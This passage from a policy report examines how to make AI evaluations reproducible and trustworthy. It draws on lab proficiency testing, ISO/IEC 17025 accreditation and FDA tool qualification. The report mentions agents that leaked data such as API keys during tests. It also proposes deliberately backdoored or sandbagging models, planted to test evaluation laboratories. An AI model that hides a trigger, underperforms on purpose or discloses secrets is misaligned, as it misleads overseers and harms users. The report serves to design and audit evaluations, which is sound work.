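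Some of the smaller differences come from how Singapore counted unfinished runs. It stopped 17 of its 180 runs on Korea's scenarios at the step limit and left them out of its percentages. Korea had no such runs. If Singapore had counted its 17 as failures, its results for the three models would have been 20.0, 33.3 and 16.7 percent, all within 2 points of Korea's. A written protocol could specify how to count unfinished runs.

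The choice of pipeline could also change which model looks best. On Korea's scenarios, Model B met the largest share of correctness criteria in Singapore's runs, but Model A did in Korea's. Both institutes nevertheless found that no model was reliably correct and safe across the scenarios, and that agents often completed a task while mishandling data. These findings are more credible because both pipelines produced them.

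An earlier round produced much wider gaps. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (January 2026) reports that the share of fully correct and safe runs for three models was about 39, 14 and 2 percent in Singapore, but 8, 3 and 0 percent in Korea. The institutes attributed the gaps to differences in their set-up and in the software around the model. They refined the test before the later round but also changed the models, so it is unclear how much of the closer agreement came from better test design.

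Grading also improved between the rounds. In January, people and the automated judge disagreed on 18 percent of the safety criteria that people checked at each institute. In the later round, they disagreed on 0.5 percent in Singapore and 4.7 percent in Korea. The criteria were narrow and factual, such as whether an email disclosed an API key (a kind of password for software), which leaves a judge less to interpret than whether it disclosed "sensitive information."

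### Agreement or best performance

The pilot's two benchmarks illustrate a trade-off. If every laboratory follows one protocol, the results will probably agree, but they may all understate what the model can do. Letting each laboratory choose the best prompt and tools it can find may bring one of them closer to the model's full ability, but the results will vary more.

Suppose SQuAD 2.0 measured a dangerous ability, and a developer had to add safeguards at a score of 80. If all three institutes had used the UK's prompt, they would probably have agreed on a score near 73, and the developer would have added no safeguards. But the US prompt produced 82.7. The institutes' agreement would have shown only that they could reproduce a test that understated the model's performance by nearly 10 points.

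ISO's procedure can make this worse if evaluators apply it mechanically, because it estimates a general average and flags laboratories that are far from it. The average is the wrong summary when the aim is to measure a model's best performance, and the outlying laboratory may be the one that found the right prompt. Or it may have made a mistake, such as letting the answers leak into the prompt, so the other laboratories should rerun its exact set-up. They should use fresh questions, because the highest of several scores is partly luck and a prompt can be tuned too closely to the questions used to develop it.

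Free elicitation also makes it harder to compare models, since a higher score may reflect a more skilful or better-funded team. A compromise is to fix the effort instead of the prompt. Every team could have the same time limit, computing budget and practice questions, and would have to record what it tried. This is consistent with the recommendation of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science to search briefly for good settings for each model before the full test.

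The right design therefore depends on the decision. A hospital choosing between two models needs a fixed protocol, ideally with the prompt its staff will use. It can accept scores below the models' best, as long as the prompt doesn't favour one of them. A regulator considering a test for general use needs the full ISO experiment, with several models of different ability and more laboratories than any of these exercises had. This is because it has to know how much two laboratories' results may differ before it can set a pass mark.

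To judge whether a model is too dangerous to release, several teams should be free to try many prompts, because a determined attacker can do the same and needs only one that works. The decision should rest on the highest score that another team can reproduce. To check whether a finding depends on one institute's software, separate pipelines, as used in the Korea–Singapore test, are more informative than a shared one. If the institutes had used the same code, a fault in it would have affected both sets of results, which could then have matched even though they were wrong.

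## Checking that an evaluation laboratory is competent

In the International Network's 2024 pilot, the Singapore institute's first score on a set of mathematics problems was about 6 points too low because of faults in its set-up. The institute discovered this because two others were running the same test. A laboratory working alone has no other results to compare with its own, and its clients usually can't tell good work from bad. Other fields check laboratories by sending them test items with known answers and having outside assessors inspect how they work.

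### How proficiency testing grades a laboratory

Proficiency testing is an interlaboratory comparison used to judge whether each laboratory performs well enough. The organiser sends every laboratory the same item and compares each result with an assigned value, which is its best estimate of the right answer. It also sets a tolerance, the standard deviation it considers acceptable. The grade is a z-score:

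z = (result − assigned value) / tolerance

By convention, a z-score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, one between 2 and 3 in either direction is a warning, and one beyond 3 in either direction is a failure. According to an article in CLN, a magazine for laboratory medicine, US organisers moved to a limit of 3 for many tests once the law attached penalties to failure, because a limit of 2 could fail 5 percent of laboratories on any given test.

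Suppose an organiser had set an assigned value of 95.8 percent for the pilot's mathematics test (the average of the three institutes' final scores) and a tolerance of 1.5 points. Singapore's first score, 89.9, would get a z-score of (89.9 − 95.8)/1.5, or −3.9, a clear failure. Its corrected score, 96.2, would get a z-score of 0.3.

The organiser should base the tolerance on what users need or on how closely good laboratories agree. If the organiser used the spread of the results it received, a bad result would widen the tolerance. The pilot's first three scores averaged 93.7 with a standard deviation of 3.4, which would give Singapore a z-score of only −1.1. None of the three could have failed under this method, because the largest possible z-score in a group of n laboratories is (n − 1)/√n. This limit is 1.15 for three laboratories and exceeds 3 only when there are at least eleven.

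The assigned value can also mislead. Ideally it comes from a reference method, but US organisers generally compare a laboratory with others that use the same instrument and method (Peterson, Hill and colleagues, *Review of Proficiency Testing Services for Clinical Laboratories in the United States*, 2008). If one manufacturer's analysers all read high, the laboratories that use them can pass even though their results are wrong.

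### Accreditation and who checks the accreditors

Accreditation is a formal finding by an outside body that a laboratory is competent to carry out particular tests. The usual criterion is ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. It requires a laboratory to be impartial, employ competent staff, confirm that its methods suit their purpose, use traceable references and evaluate the uncertainty of its results. It also requires the laboratory to compare its results with those of other laboratories, through proficiency testing where a suitable programme exists, but it doesn't prescribe how to do any test.

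Assessors read the laboratory's records and watch its staff at work. Accreditation covers only the tests it lists, so a laboratory accredited to measure lead in water is not automatically accredited to measure arsenic.

A national accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), usually assesses the laboratory. Under an international recognition arrangement, accreditation bodies evaluate one another across countries against their own standard, ISO/IEC 17011, with no final authority above them. Organisers of proficiency tests can also seek accreditation, under ISO/IEC 17043.

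Accreditation bodies have begun to take an interest in AI. UKAS and the testing industry's trade association formed a consortium on quality in AI, which the International Accreditation Forum has joined. The consortium's stated aims, such as promoting "safe and ethical AI", are still much too general to serve as a list of tests a laboratory could be assessed on.

### What happened in clinical laboratories

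Clinical laboratories in the United States have some 80 years of experience with checking competence. In 1946 two pathologists, Belk and Sunderman, sent samples to about 50 volunteer laboratories in and around Pennsylvania, and published the results in 1947. According to *External proficiency testing exercises* (Doxiadis and Lehmann, 2024), 35 of the 72 haemoglobin results were unsatisfactory (49 percent), as were 43 of the 103 glucose results (42 percent).

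The differences were large enough to change how a doctor would have treated a patient, according to *Summary of Workshop 1* (1995), the record of a meeting on proficiency testing. When asked for the reasons, the laboratories' directors most often blamed a shortage of technicians and the poor training of those they had.

The College of American Pathologists responded with a voluntary national programme. *Seventy-five years of service*, a history of the programme, reports that some 500 laboratories were returning results from each mailing by 1949. The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Act of 1967 made proficiency testing compulsory for laboratories that worked across state lines, and amendments in 1988 extended the requirement to every laboratory that does more than the simplest tests. For most substances the regulations cover, a laboratory receives five samples at least three times a year and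 must get at least four right each time.

This rule is lenient in any one round, but repeating the test makes it stricter. If a laboratory gets 30 percent of samples wrong, and its errors are independent, it will pass a given round 53 percent of the time but all three rounds in a year only 15 percent of the time.

Evidence is mixed on whether compulsory proficiency testing made laboratories more accurate. Finkel and Miller (1973), in *A Proficiency Test Assessment of Clinical Laboratory Capability in the United States*, tested about 1,000 laboratories for the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST). Laboratories licensed under the 1967 Act misidentified 7.6 percent of bacteria, compared with 16.5 percent at other large laboratories. They credited proficiency testing for the difference, though they thought even 7.6 percent was too high for common bacteria in pure cultures. The licensed laboratories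 did no better than the others in blood chemistry and blood counts.

The comparison was imperfect because every laboratory had volunteered, and state programmes required some of the unlicensed ones to take proficiency tests too. The finding about chemistry is perhaps more useful, because Finkel and Miller traced much of the poor work to outdated techniques. They recommended basing the tolerance on the better methods, so that laboratories that kept using old ones would be more likely to fail.

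Proficiency testing clearly exposed poor work, but later evidence doesn't settle how much it improved that work. Lott, Manning and Kyler (1989), in *Proficiency testing in a medical-needs context*, reported that common blood chemistry tests had become steadily more precise over 20 years and suggested that proficiency testing may have been the reason. Evenson (1988), in *Inaccuracies in Clinical Chemical Analysis*, credited reference materials and better methods with improving accuracy over much the same period. Data presented at the 1995 workshop showed that laboratories did better the longer they had been enrolled in proficiency testing, but good laboratories may also be more likely to enrol early and stay.

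Some laboratories also gave the test samples special treatment. Peterson and colleagues describe anecdotal reports of laboratories that analysed each test sample several times and reported the average, gave the samples to their best analyst, or compared answers with another laboratory before submitting them. The 1988 amendments and their regulations banned these practices. But staff can often recognise a test sample by its container or label, so the ban is hard to enforce.

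Blind testing, in which staff don't know that a sample is a test, largely solves this. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center does it. The centre studied how evidence reaches each of its sections, from toxicology to fingerprints, and made test cases that look like real ones. It runs these in addition to the open tests that accreditation requires.

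Open tests may still be a fair guide to ordinary work. New York State scientists used reference methods to remeasure samples that laboratories had already analysed. The laboratories' errors were small and similar in size to those in the state's proficiency tests.

### What a version for AI would need

The organiser would need a model or system whose true performance it knows. The simplest choice is a frozen open-weight model that several reference laboratories have run many times using a fixed procedure. Each participant would follow the same procedure and get a z-score. The organiser should not use the participants' average as the assigned value, because Peterson and colleagues say a stable average needs at least about 20 laboratories, and few AI tests are likely to attract that many.

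Reproducing a score would expose faults like those in Singapore's set-up, but it wouldn't show whether a laboratory can find a problem that nobody has told it to look for. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* describes a test for veterinary laboratories that comes closer to showing this. Participants have to work out which poison is present, as they would with a sick animal.

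An organiser testing AI evaluation laboratories could plant a flaw in a model, for instance by training it to reveal passwords whenever a request mentions a certain company. The organiser would have to mix altered models with unaltered ones, because otherwise a laboratory could pass by reporting a flaw in every model. With five of each, a laboratory that tossed a coin for every model would have about a 1 percent chance of getting at least nine of the ten right.

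Tests of elicitation need a different pass mark. A laboratory that scores above the assigned value gets a worse z-score, even though it may have found a better prompt. The organiser could instead train a capable model to perform badly unless prompted in a particular way, then pass any laboratory that recovers most of the model's known ability.

Testing a laboratory without its knowledge would be difficult, since evaluators normally know whose model they are testing. A developer could help by commissioning a seemingly ordinary evaluation of a model that the test organiser had altered. Grading is easier to test this way, because the organiser could add transcripts with agreed verdicts to a routine batch.

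The tests also have to be hard enough. *Blind testing in firearms* cites several scholars who found forensic proficiency tests too easy. Participants in the 1995 workshop said that when failure brings punishment, organisers can avoid difficult samples to keep too many laboratories from failing. An AI scheme could begin by giving each laboratory's results only to that laboratory, and add penalties later.

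### Current proposals and the question of who pays

Governments and companies are asking for outside evaluation before anyone has settled who is qualified to do it. *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. A White House accord with large AI companies, released on 29 September 2026, calls for outside assessment of their safeguards. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor or what independence requires. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would probably gain from stricter entry rules.

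Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make evaluation results useful now that major companies have promised outside evaluators access to their operations. The distinction between access and evidence matters for accreditation because a laboratory with full access can still report the wrong score if its software is faulty.

The most complete institutional proposal is the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). The US government would create a clearinghouse that accredits auditors against minimum standards, assigns them to audits, and pays them from a fee that AI companies opt into. The proposal is based partly on financial auditing, where an independent board under government oversight accredits the firms that audit public companies.

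The strongest part of the plan is that the clearinghouse assigns the evaluator. An evaluator that a developer has chosen may soften its findings in the hope of another contract, even if its fee is fixed. When the clearinghouse chooses, the developer can't reward a favorable report with more work. The weak point is that the fee is optional, so a developer that expects bad results can stay out unless customers or the law push it to join.

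For now, developers often pay their evaluators directly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a pooled fund.

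Evaluators have written some rules for themselves. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published a standard and checklist called AEF-1, according to the *Governance* page of Transluce, which founded and chairs the forum. AEF-1 bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, published in September 2026, added that evaluators inside AI companies should have no other significant business with those companies and should accept no payment that depends on the findings.

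Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds large gaps in AEF-1. Its checklist covers whether staff currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not whether they recently did or have a job offer. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about the previous 48 months. In one assessment of Anthropic, an evaluator was discussing a job with the company, but the checklist still accurately recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman also notes that AEF-1 doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator.

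The European Union's AI Office is developing a system to score outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It discussed a proposal with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, says the office's views may still change. AIUC-1, a certification that is already available, includes quarterly retesting, but it applies to AI agents rather than the laboratories that test them.

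### Whether accreditation would come too early

One objection to accreditation now is that it would fix immature methods in place. Laboratories would build their work around whatever the assessors check, and would adopt a better test only after the rules changed. Clinical testing gives the objection some support. US regulators listed the substances that required proficiency testing in 1992. Fifteen years later, Peterson and colleagues found that the list still included a test that had fallen out of wide use and omitted newer ones such as troponin, a marker of heart damage. By then, tests without the requirement outnumbered those on the list.

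The objection is weaker against checking whether a laboratory can state the error in its own results. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government post from ISED, already proposes a confidence interval for almost every evaluation.

An organiser could check such intervals today. It could run a frozen model many times on 10,000 questions to establish its accuracy on the full set. It would then send each laboratory a random 500 of those questions and ask for an estimate of the accuracy on all 10,000, with a 95 percent interval. In the earlier budget for a 500-question benchmark, the choice of questions and run-to-run variation together gave a standard uncertainty of about 1.5 points. A laboratory that counted only run-to-run variation would report ±0.9 points, and its interval would miss the full-set accuracy more than half the time.

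Over 20 such exercises, a competent laboratory should miss about once. It would miss four or more times by chance less than 2 percent of the time, so that many misses would be good grounds for failing a laboratory. The organiser would also need to limit the width of the intervals, because a laboratory that always reported ±30 points would hardly ever miss. This does not require agreement on which benchmark is best, and laboratories could change their methods freely as long as their intervals reflected their actual uncertainty.

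Passing these exercises would show only a narrow kind of competence, though. A laboratory could pass every one and still use a benchmark that has little to do with the danger in question, or fail to bring out what a model can do. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. That could easily happen if a developer advertised that an accredited laboratory had tested its model for chemical misuse when the accreditation covered only the laboratory's statistics. Accreditors could reduce the risk by listing the tests each accreditation covers, as they do under ISO/IEC 17025, and by requiring laboratories to print that list in their reports.

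## Getting a regulator to accept an evaluation method

A regulator may refuse to rely on a test even if it is valid, has a known error and gives the same result in several competent laboratories. Unless the regulator commits in advance to accepting the test, each company that uses it has to argue for it from the beginning, and different officials may reach different answers. The FDA deals with this through qualification, its decision that anyone may rely on a tool within a stated context of use, but AI evaluation has no equivalent.

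### The FDA's three submissions

The FDA began qualifying drug development tools on its own initiative in 2007, and Congress put the process into law in December 2016, as section 507 of the drug law. It covers biomarkers, measures of how patients feel and function (mostly questionnaires), certain animal models and any other method the agency finds useful. Companies, universities and consortia can all apply. The FDA's *Qualification Process for Drug Development Tools* (2020) sets out three submissions:

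1. **Letter of intent.** The applicant describes the tool, the need for it, the proposed context of use and the scientific rationale. The FDA aims to answer within 3 months.
2. **Qualification plan.** The applicant sets out the existing data, the gaps and the studies that will fill them. The target is 6 months.
3. **Full qualification package.** The applicant submits all the studies and analyses, usually with data on each subject. The target is 10 months, and the FDA then either qualifies the tool, perhaps for a different use from the one proposed, or declines.

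The review period starts only when the FDA has judged a submission complete, and the completeness check has no target time. A committee of the agency's scientists and senior medical officers decides at each stage, and an applicant can't move to the next stage until the committee accepts the current submission. The second stage is probably the most useful to copy, because it lets reviewers ask for blinded graders or more varied subjects before the applicant has paid for the studies.

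Once the FDA has qualified a tool, any drug developer may use it within its context of use to support any application. Qualification does not approve a drug or oblige anyone to use the tool. It also does not endorse one brand of test, so a developer may measure the same biomarker differently after showing that the two methods are equivalent. The FDA can modify or withdraw a qualification if new evidence undermines it. Applicants can widen the context of use later, and the FDA's *Drug Development Tool (DDT) qualification process* advises them to choose the initial scope carefully.

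The agency's device centre has a separate programme for medical device development tools, in which applicants submit a proposal and then a qualification package. The two programmes can treat the same tool differently. *Has FDA's Drug Development Tools Qualification Program Improved Drug Development?* (Yang, Bousnina and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a questionnaire for heart failure patients. The device centre qualified it for use as a primary or secondary endpoint, an outcome on which a trial's conclusions can be based, but the drug centre qualified it only as a "measure" that needed more development work.

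A third route, ISTAND, covers novel tools such as organs-on-chips and AI-based methods. It uses the same three submissions, according to the FDA's *ISTAND Pilot Program Submission Process*. The agency started ISTAND as a pilot in 2020 and has since made it permanent.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) gives confidential advice to applicants who are still planning their studies. After public consultation, it also publishes opinions on whether a method is acceptable for a particular use.

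### Seven urine markers of kidney damage

Both agencies tried out their procedures on the same problem, detecting kidney damage caused by drugs. Companies look for this damage in rats before they test a drug in people. The most reliable method is to examine kidney tissue under a microscope, but this is rarely practical in a patient. The usual blood tests, for creatinine and urea nitrogen, often miss early damage.

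The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium, a group in which drug companies share safety research, considered 22 other markers and submitted seven, all measured in urine. Scientists at Novartis, Merck and the FDA contributed data from 43 rat studies lasting up to about three weeks. They gave the rats substances known to harm the kidneys, and some that do not, and measured the markers. Pathologists then graded the tissue damage from 0 to 5.

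The consortium used the area under the curve (AUC) to score how well each marker separated injured rats from uninjured ones. The European Medicines Agency's *Final Conclusions on the Pilot Joint EMEA/FDA VXDS Experience* (2009) gives these results for the Novartis rats:

| Damaged part of the kidney | Injured / uninjured rats | Creatinine | Urea nitrogen | New markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tubules, which reabsorb useful substances | 135 / 604 | 0.72 | 0.75 | KIM-1 0.89, clusterin 0.85 |
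| Glomeruli, which filter the blood | 41 / 698 | 0.55 | 0.74 | Cystatin C 0.90, β2-microglobulin 0.89, total protein 0.86 |

The new markers look much better than the old ones, although total protein's lead over urea nitrogen was not statistically significant. The FDA's reviewers were more cautious. *Review of Qualification Data for Biomarkers of Nephrotoxicity* (Blank, De Felice and colleagues, 2009) lists nine limitations of the studies behind these figures, and several would apply equally to AI benchmarks.

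One was the small number of substances. The Novartis figures came from more than 700 rats but only eight toxic substances, and only two substances, cisplatin and gentamicin, had been tested at all three sites. A company wants to know whether a marker will work for its new drug, and dosing a hundred more rats with cisplatin would give it little evidence about that. The studies also included few harmless substances. Novartis had tested KIM-1 on two, and Merck had not measured KIM-1 for any of its nine.

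The tissue grades were imperfect too. Most of the pathologists knew which treatment each animal had received, so they may have looked harder for slight damage in the dosed rats, which would make the markers seem more accurate than they were. They also graded each animal from one thin slice of one kidney.

Blank and colleagues also found that, at the highest dose of mercury, KIM-1 rose less than creatinine even though the tissue damage received the highest possible score. Perhaps the dying cells had stopped making the protein. Each group had only three animals, but the result suggests that a marker can fail when the damage is worst.

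The FDA accepted all seven markers anyway, but only for a narrow use. *Review Submission of the Qualification of Seven Biomarkers of Drug-Induced Nephrotoxicity*, the FDA's letter of 14 April 2008, allows companies to report the markers voluntarily in rat studies, in addition to the blood tests and tissue examination. The consortium had also proposed using five of the markers in early human trials when rat studies raised concerns. The FDA did not qualify any of them for routine monitoring of patients and left their use in trials to case-by-case decisions. The European Medicines Agency reached essentially the same conclusions.

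This was a sensible way to handle weak evidence. If KIM-1 missed some damage in a rat, the pathologist could still find it under the microscope, so a wrong reading would do little harm. Meanwhile, companies that used the markers would produce the data needed for a wider claim. A successor project did not give the FDA data on a panel of six urine markers for use in people until July 2015, and the agency qualified the panel in 2018 for early trials in healthy volunteers.

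### A slow and little-used programme

In *Hurry Up and Wait*, Collins, Allen and colleagues (2025) examined the FDA's biomarker programme up to July 2025. They work for Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy group that wants the programme reformed. The agency had accepted 61 of the 99 listed projects and qualified 8, all 8 under the pre-2016 procedure. About half of the accepted projects had not got past the letter of intent.

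Yang and colleagues, most of whom work for the drug company Genentech, did the same for measures of how patients feel and function. By October 2024 the FDA had listed 86 such measures, qualified 7 and rejected one at the last stage. Qualification took six years on average, and the FDA had not yet qualified any measure submitted since the 2016 law.

| Stage | FDA's target (months) | Biomarkers (median months) | Patient measures (average months) |
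|---|---|---|---|
| Review of letter of intent | 3 | 6 | 3.6 |
| Applicant prepares plan | none | 32 | not reported |
| Review of plan | 6 | 14 | 8.4 |
| Review of full package | 10 | not available | 12.5 |

The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable because Collins and colleagues counted from the day the applicant sent a document, whereas Yang and colleagues counted from the day the FDA judged it complete, when the agency starts counting toward its target. The biomarker column therefore overstates how far the FDA missed its targets. The initial check took 27 days on average for a patient measure's letter of intent and 76 days for a plan, so it probably explains only part of the delay. The samples are also small, with 13 biomarker plans and 5 full packages for patient measures.

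The longest stage is the applicant's preparation of a plan, which took a median of 32 months, and 47 months for surrogate endpoints. Faster reviewers would not shorten this stage much, although clearer advice at the start might.

Drug companies have made little use of the qualified patient measures. Only three of the seven had been used to help assess medicines, 11 in all, and none had served as a primary endpoint. When one company asked to use a qualified lung disease questionnaire as a secondary endpoint, the FDA replied that it was better suited to exploratory use. The labels of three lung drugs instead cite an older questionnaire that the agency had never qualified. This is a more serious failing than the delays, because qualification is meant to spare companies from arguing with the FDA over whether a measure is suitable.

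The programme has sped up a little since. The FDA qualified three biomarkers in November and December 2025, its first since 2018. They included AIM-NASH, an AI system that scores liver biopsies, and bone mineral density, the programme's first surrogate endpoint. The agency had qualified 20 tools of all kinds by January 2026, 11 of them biomarkers, according to *PDUFA VIII Could Boost US FDA Biomarker Qualification Program Resources, Incentives*, an article in the drug industry publication Pink Sheet.

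At a meeting in December 2025, FDA staff blamed the delays on shortages, saying that experts from other divisions were often unavailable to review submissions. Companies pay the FDA fees to review their drugs, but none of that money is set aside for qualification. AgencyIQ's *At Friends of Cancer Research meeting, excitement over novel cancer biomarkers* points out that the law doesn't set deadlines for qualification either. A reviewer who has both a qualification plan and a drug application with a due date will naturally deal with the application first.

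More staff would not fix the weak incentives to develop tools. Michael Montalto, who helped take AIM-NASH through its five-year qualification, told Pink Sheet that drug companies "aren't in the business of developing drug development tools" and that toolmakers can't be sure of a market after qualification. The FDA also publishes much of what applicants submit, which deters small firms whose tool is their main asset. An early version of the 2016 legislation included a confidential route, but the agency opposed it for lack of resources.

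Several fixes are under discussion. A proposed agreement between the FDA and industry for 2028 to 2032 would apply lessons from biomarker qualification to routine drug reviews, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). A working group convened by Friends of Cancer Research wants risk-based tiers of qualification, which would require legislation, according to Pink Sheet's *Tiered, Risk-Based Approach Could Increase US FDA Biomarker Qualification Utility*. Janet Woodcock, who signed the 2008 kidney letter, expects patient groups, professional bodies and industry to lead biomarker development for the next few years because the FDA has lost so many staff.

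### Accepting a tool in a single application

A company doesn't have to wait for a tool to be qualified. It can propose the tool in its own drug application, and the division reviewing the drug can agree to it. Friends of Cancer Research's *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program* notes that many biomarkers gain acceptance this way. The company has a strong reason to pay for the evidence, and the reviewers must make a decision by a deadline.

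However, evidence submitted in an individual application usually stays in the company's confidential file, so the next company has to start again and may meet a division that takes a different view. Tala Fakhouri, formerly a senior AI official at the FDA's drug centre, told Pink Sheet that the agency saw the same errors in submission after submission. This route also works poorly for a biomarker whose validation needs pooled data from several companies. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *Advancing Biomarker Utilization in Regulatory Review* (2026), a preliminary road map, looks for ways to reuse evidence from individual applications without formal qualification.

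As a compromise, Fakhouri suggested that the FDA qualify the measurement method once, for everyone (analytical validation), and that each company then show in its own application that the measurement matters for its disease (clinical validation).

### What European law requires of AI evaluations

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. It requires providers to evaluate these models using standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and to conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

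The general-purpose AI code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Under its safety chapter, evaluations should be internally and externally valid, and others should be able to reproduce them. Evaluators should elicit at least as much capability from the model as a realistic misuser could, and should guard against a model that underperforms on purpose. Companies should also use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

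These are good requirements, but they don't specify which evaluations meet them. Neither the Act nor the code names a body to qualify a method, so a developer that believes its chemistry test is externally valid has nowhere to apply for a decision that other developers could rely on. The scoring system that the EU's AI Office is developing would assess outside evaluators, not the tests they use.

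The Act contains partial substitutes. Once a European harmonised standard exists for these evaluations, a provider that follows it will be presumed to comply with whatever the standard covers. A provider that follows neither the code nor such a standard must show the Commission that it complies in another adequate way. This second option resembles the FDA's acceptance of a tool in a single application, and it would have the same drawback unless the Commission published its reasons.

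*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* attributes this vagueness to restraint. Evaluation changes quickly and depends on how a system is built, so detailed rules would soon be out of date. That is a fair argument against making a particular test compulsory, but a much weaker one against qualification, because qualification is voluntary and a regulator can withdraw it. A developer with a better test could still use it, but would have to justify it.

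### A specimen statement for an AI test

To qualify an AI evaluation, a regulator would have to write down what it was accepting. The example below is for a set of chemistry questions like Scale AI's DualChem. The developer wants to use the questions to decide whether a model needs a human uplift study. All figures in the example are invented.

| Entry | Specimen wording | Can present evidence fill it? |
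|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To decide whether a model needs a human uplift study on chemical misuse before release. A developer may skip the study if the model passes. | Yes. The regulator chooses the purpose. |
| Model class | General-purpose language models that the developer runs on its own servers. Excludes models whose files anyone can download. | Partly. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, but nobody has shown that equal scores mean equal danger across them. |
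| Elicitation level | Two independent teams, 80 hours each, with safeguards off and web search on. The higher score that the other team can reproduce counts. | Partly. The effort is easy to specify, but nobody knows how much a third team would add. |
| Decision threshold | The model passes if the whole 95 percent interval for its score lies below 40 percent. | No. This needs uplift studies on models with a range of scores. |
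| False-negative rate | The test passes no more than 5 percent of the models that would raise novices' success rate by 10 points or more. | No. |
| Expiry date | Twelve months after issue, or earlier if developers release a model stronger than any in the validation studies. | Partly. Any date is possible, but there is little evidence for choosing one. |

FDA qualifications have no fixed expiry date, but a regulator's statement qualifying an AI evaluation method needs one, because models that nobody had tested when the regulator signed it will soon replace the ones it covers.

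The false-negative rate is the hardest entry to fill. To estimate it, researchers need models they already know are dangerous, which they can learn only from uplift studies. Even if the test flags every dangerous model they try, they would need 59 such models to be 95 percent confident that it misses no more than 5 percent, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. With only five, the true miss rate could be as high as 45 percent at the same confidence level.

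Even 59 might be too few, because the calculation assumes that the models are independent. Researchers could produce more cases by training versions of one open-weight model on different amounts of chemistry. But a regulator needs to know whether the test will work on the next model. Twenty versions of one model would show only that it works on that model, just as twenty rats given different doses of cisplatin would show only that a toxicity test works for cisplatin.

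A regulator therefore could not responsibly issue the specimen today, but it could issue something closer to the 2008 kidney letter. Developers could use the test to decide which models to study first, but not to exempt any model from study. They could also report the test score alongside the study's results. If developers had to publish those results, or at least share them with the regulator, each study would add a model to the evidence for the missing entries.

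The other obstacle is that review is slow. For biomarkers, the three medians in the table of review times add up to 52 months, a rough guide to how long an applicant needs just to reach the final package. Epoch AI found that models tend to reach the top of a benchmark sooner than that, so a question set could easily become useless before a regulator finished reviewing it.

An AI regulator could get round this problem by following the FDA, which qualifies a biomarker rather than one brand of test for it. The regulator could qualify the procedure for writing, checking and scoring chemistry questions. A laboratory could then replace leaked or easy questions, as long as it showed on a panel of existing models that the new set gave equivalent results. Fakhouri's compromise would also help, because a regulator could check a test's statistics and grading long before there were enough uplift studies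 to set a threshold.

### Who could issue such a statement

Proposals for governing AI often don't say who should decide whether an evaluation tool is good enough to rely on. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) divides the work into laws, standards, assessment procedures, assessment tools and certification. It assigns the tools to universities, researchers and industry, and certification to developers and auditors, but it assigns no one to judge the tools.

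The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk recommends that organisations document their tests but doesn't specify what counts as sufficient. CAISI can publish methods and run tests, but no regulator has to accept the results.

Giving an agency the power to test models or block dangerous ones would not fill this gap by itself, because those powers apply to one model at a time, just as a decision on a drug application applies to one drug. A bill to create a body that approves methods would need a provision like section 507 that lets the agency accept a method for a stated use by any developer, publish its reasons, and withdraw its acceptance later. Unlike section 507, the bill should also include a dedicated budget and binding deadlines for the agency's reviews.

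## Sharing the work and the cost between rival companies

Someone has to pay for the studies behind a qualified test, but any company may then use the test for free. Suppose a test of dangerous chemistry skills cost $20 million to develop and saved each of ten AI companies $5 million. Together the companies would save $50 million, but none would pay for the test alone, because it would spend $20 million to save $5 million. If all ten shared the cost, each would pay $2 million and come out $3 million ahead. But a company that let the other nine pay would keep the full $5 million.

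Companies sometimes pay for a tool themselves when it helps one of their own products. *Biomarkers in Medicines Development* counts nine European Medicines Agency opinions that qualified biomarkers between 2008 and 2020. Three concerned markers for choosing patients for trials of a single Alzheimer's drug from Bristol-Myers Squibb. But a marker tied to one drug is of limited use to anyone else. A company working alone also has only its own data, and outsiders may reasonably distrust a test that the company designed and its own product passes.

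### How a precompetitive consortium works

Precompetitive work is work that rival companies share because they all need the result and none gains an edge by owning it. *The Role of Public–Private Partnerships in Catalyzing the Critical Path* (Maxfield, Buckman‐Garner and Parekh, 2017) lists 30 precompetitive partnerships in which the FDA's drug centre took part. Members pool money, staff and data they don't regard as trade secrets, then publish what they produce.

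A neutral host runs the meetings and holds the data. It sells no drugs, so members needn't fear that it will use their data to compete with them. A legal agreement sets out what members will share, who may see it and who owns any inventions. Without a clause on patents, a member could learn from the pooled data which marker works best, patent it and charge the others. In BizTucson's article *Critical Path Institute*, Raymond Woosley, who founded the best-known host, said that companies had worried about whether sharing data was legal, and that the consortium agreement overcame that worry.

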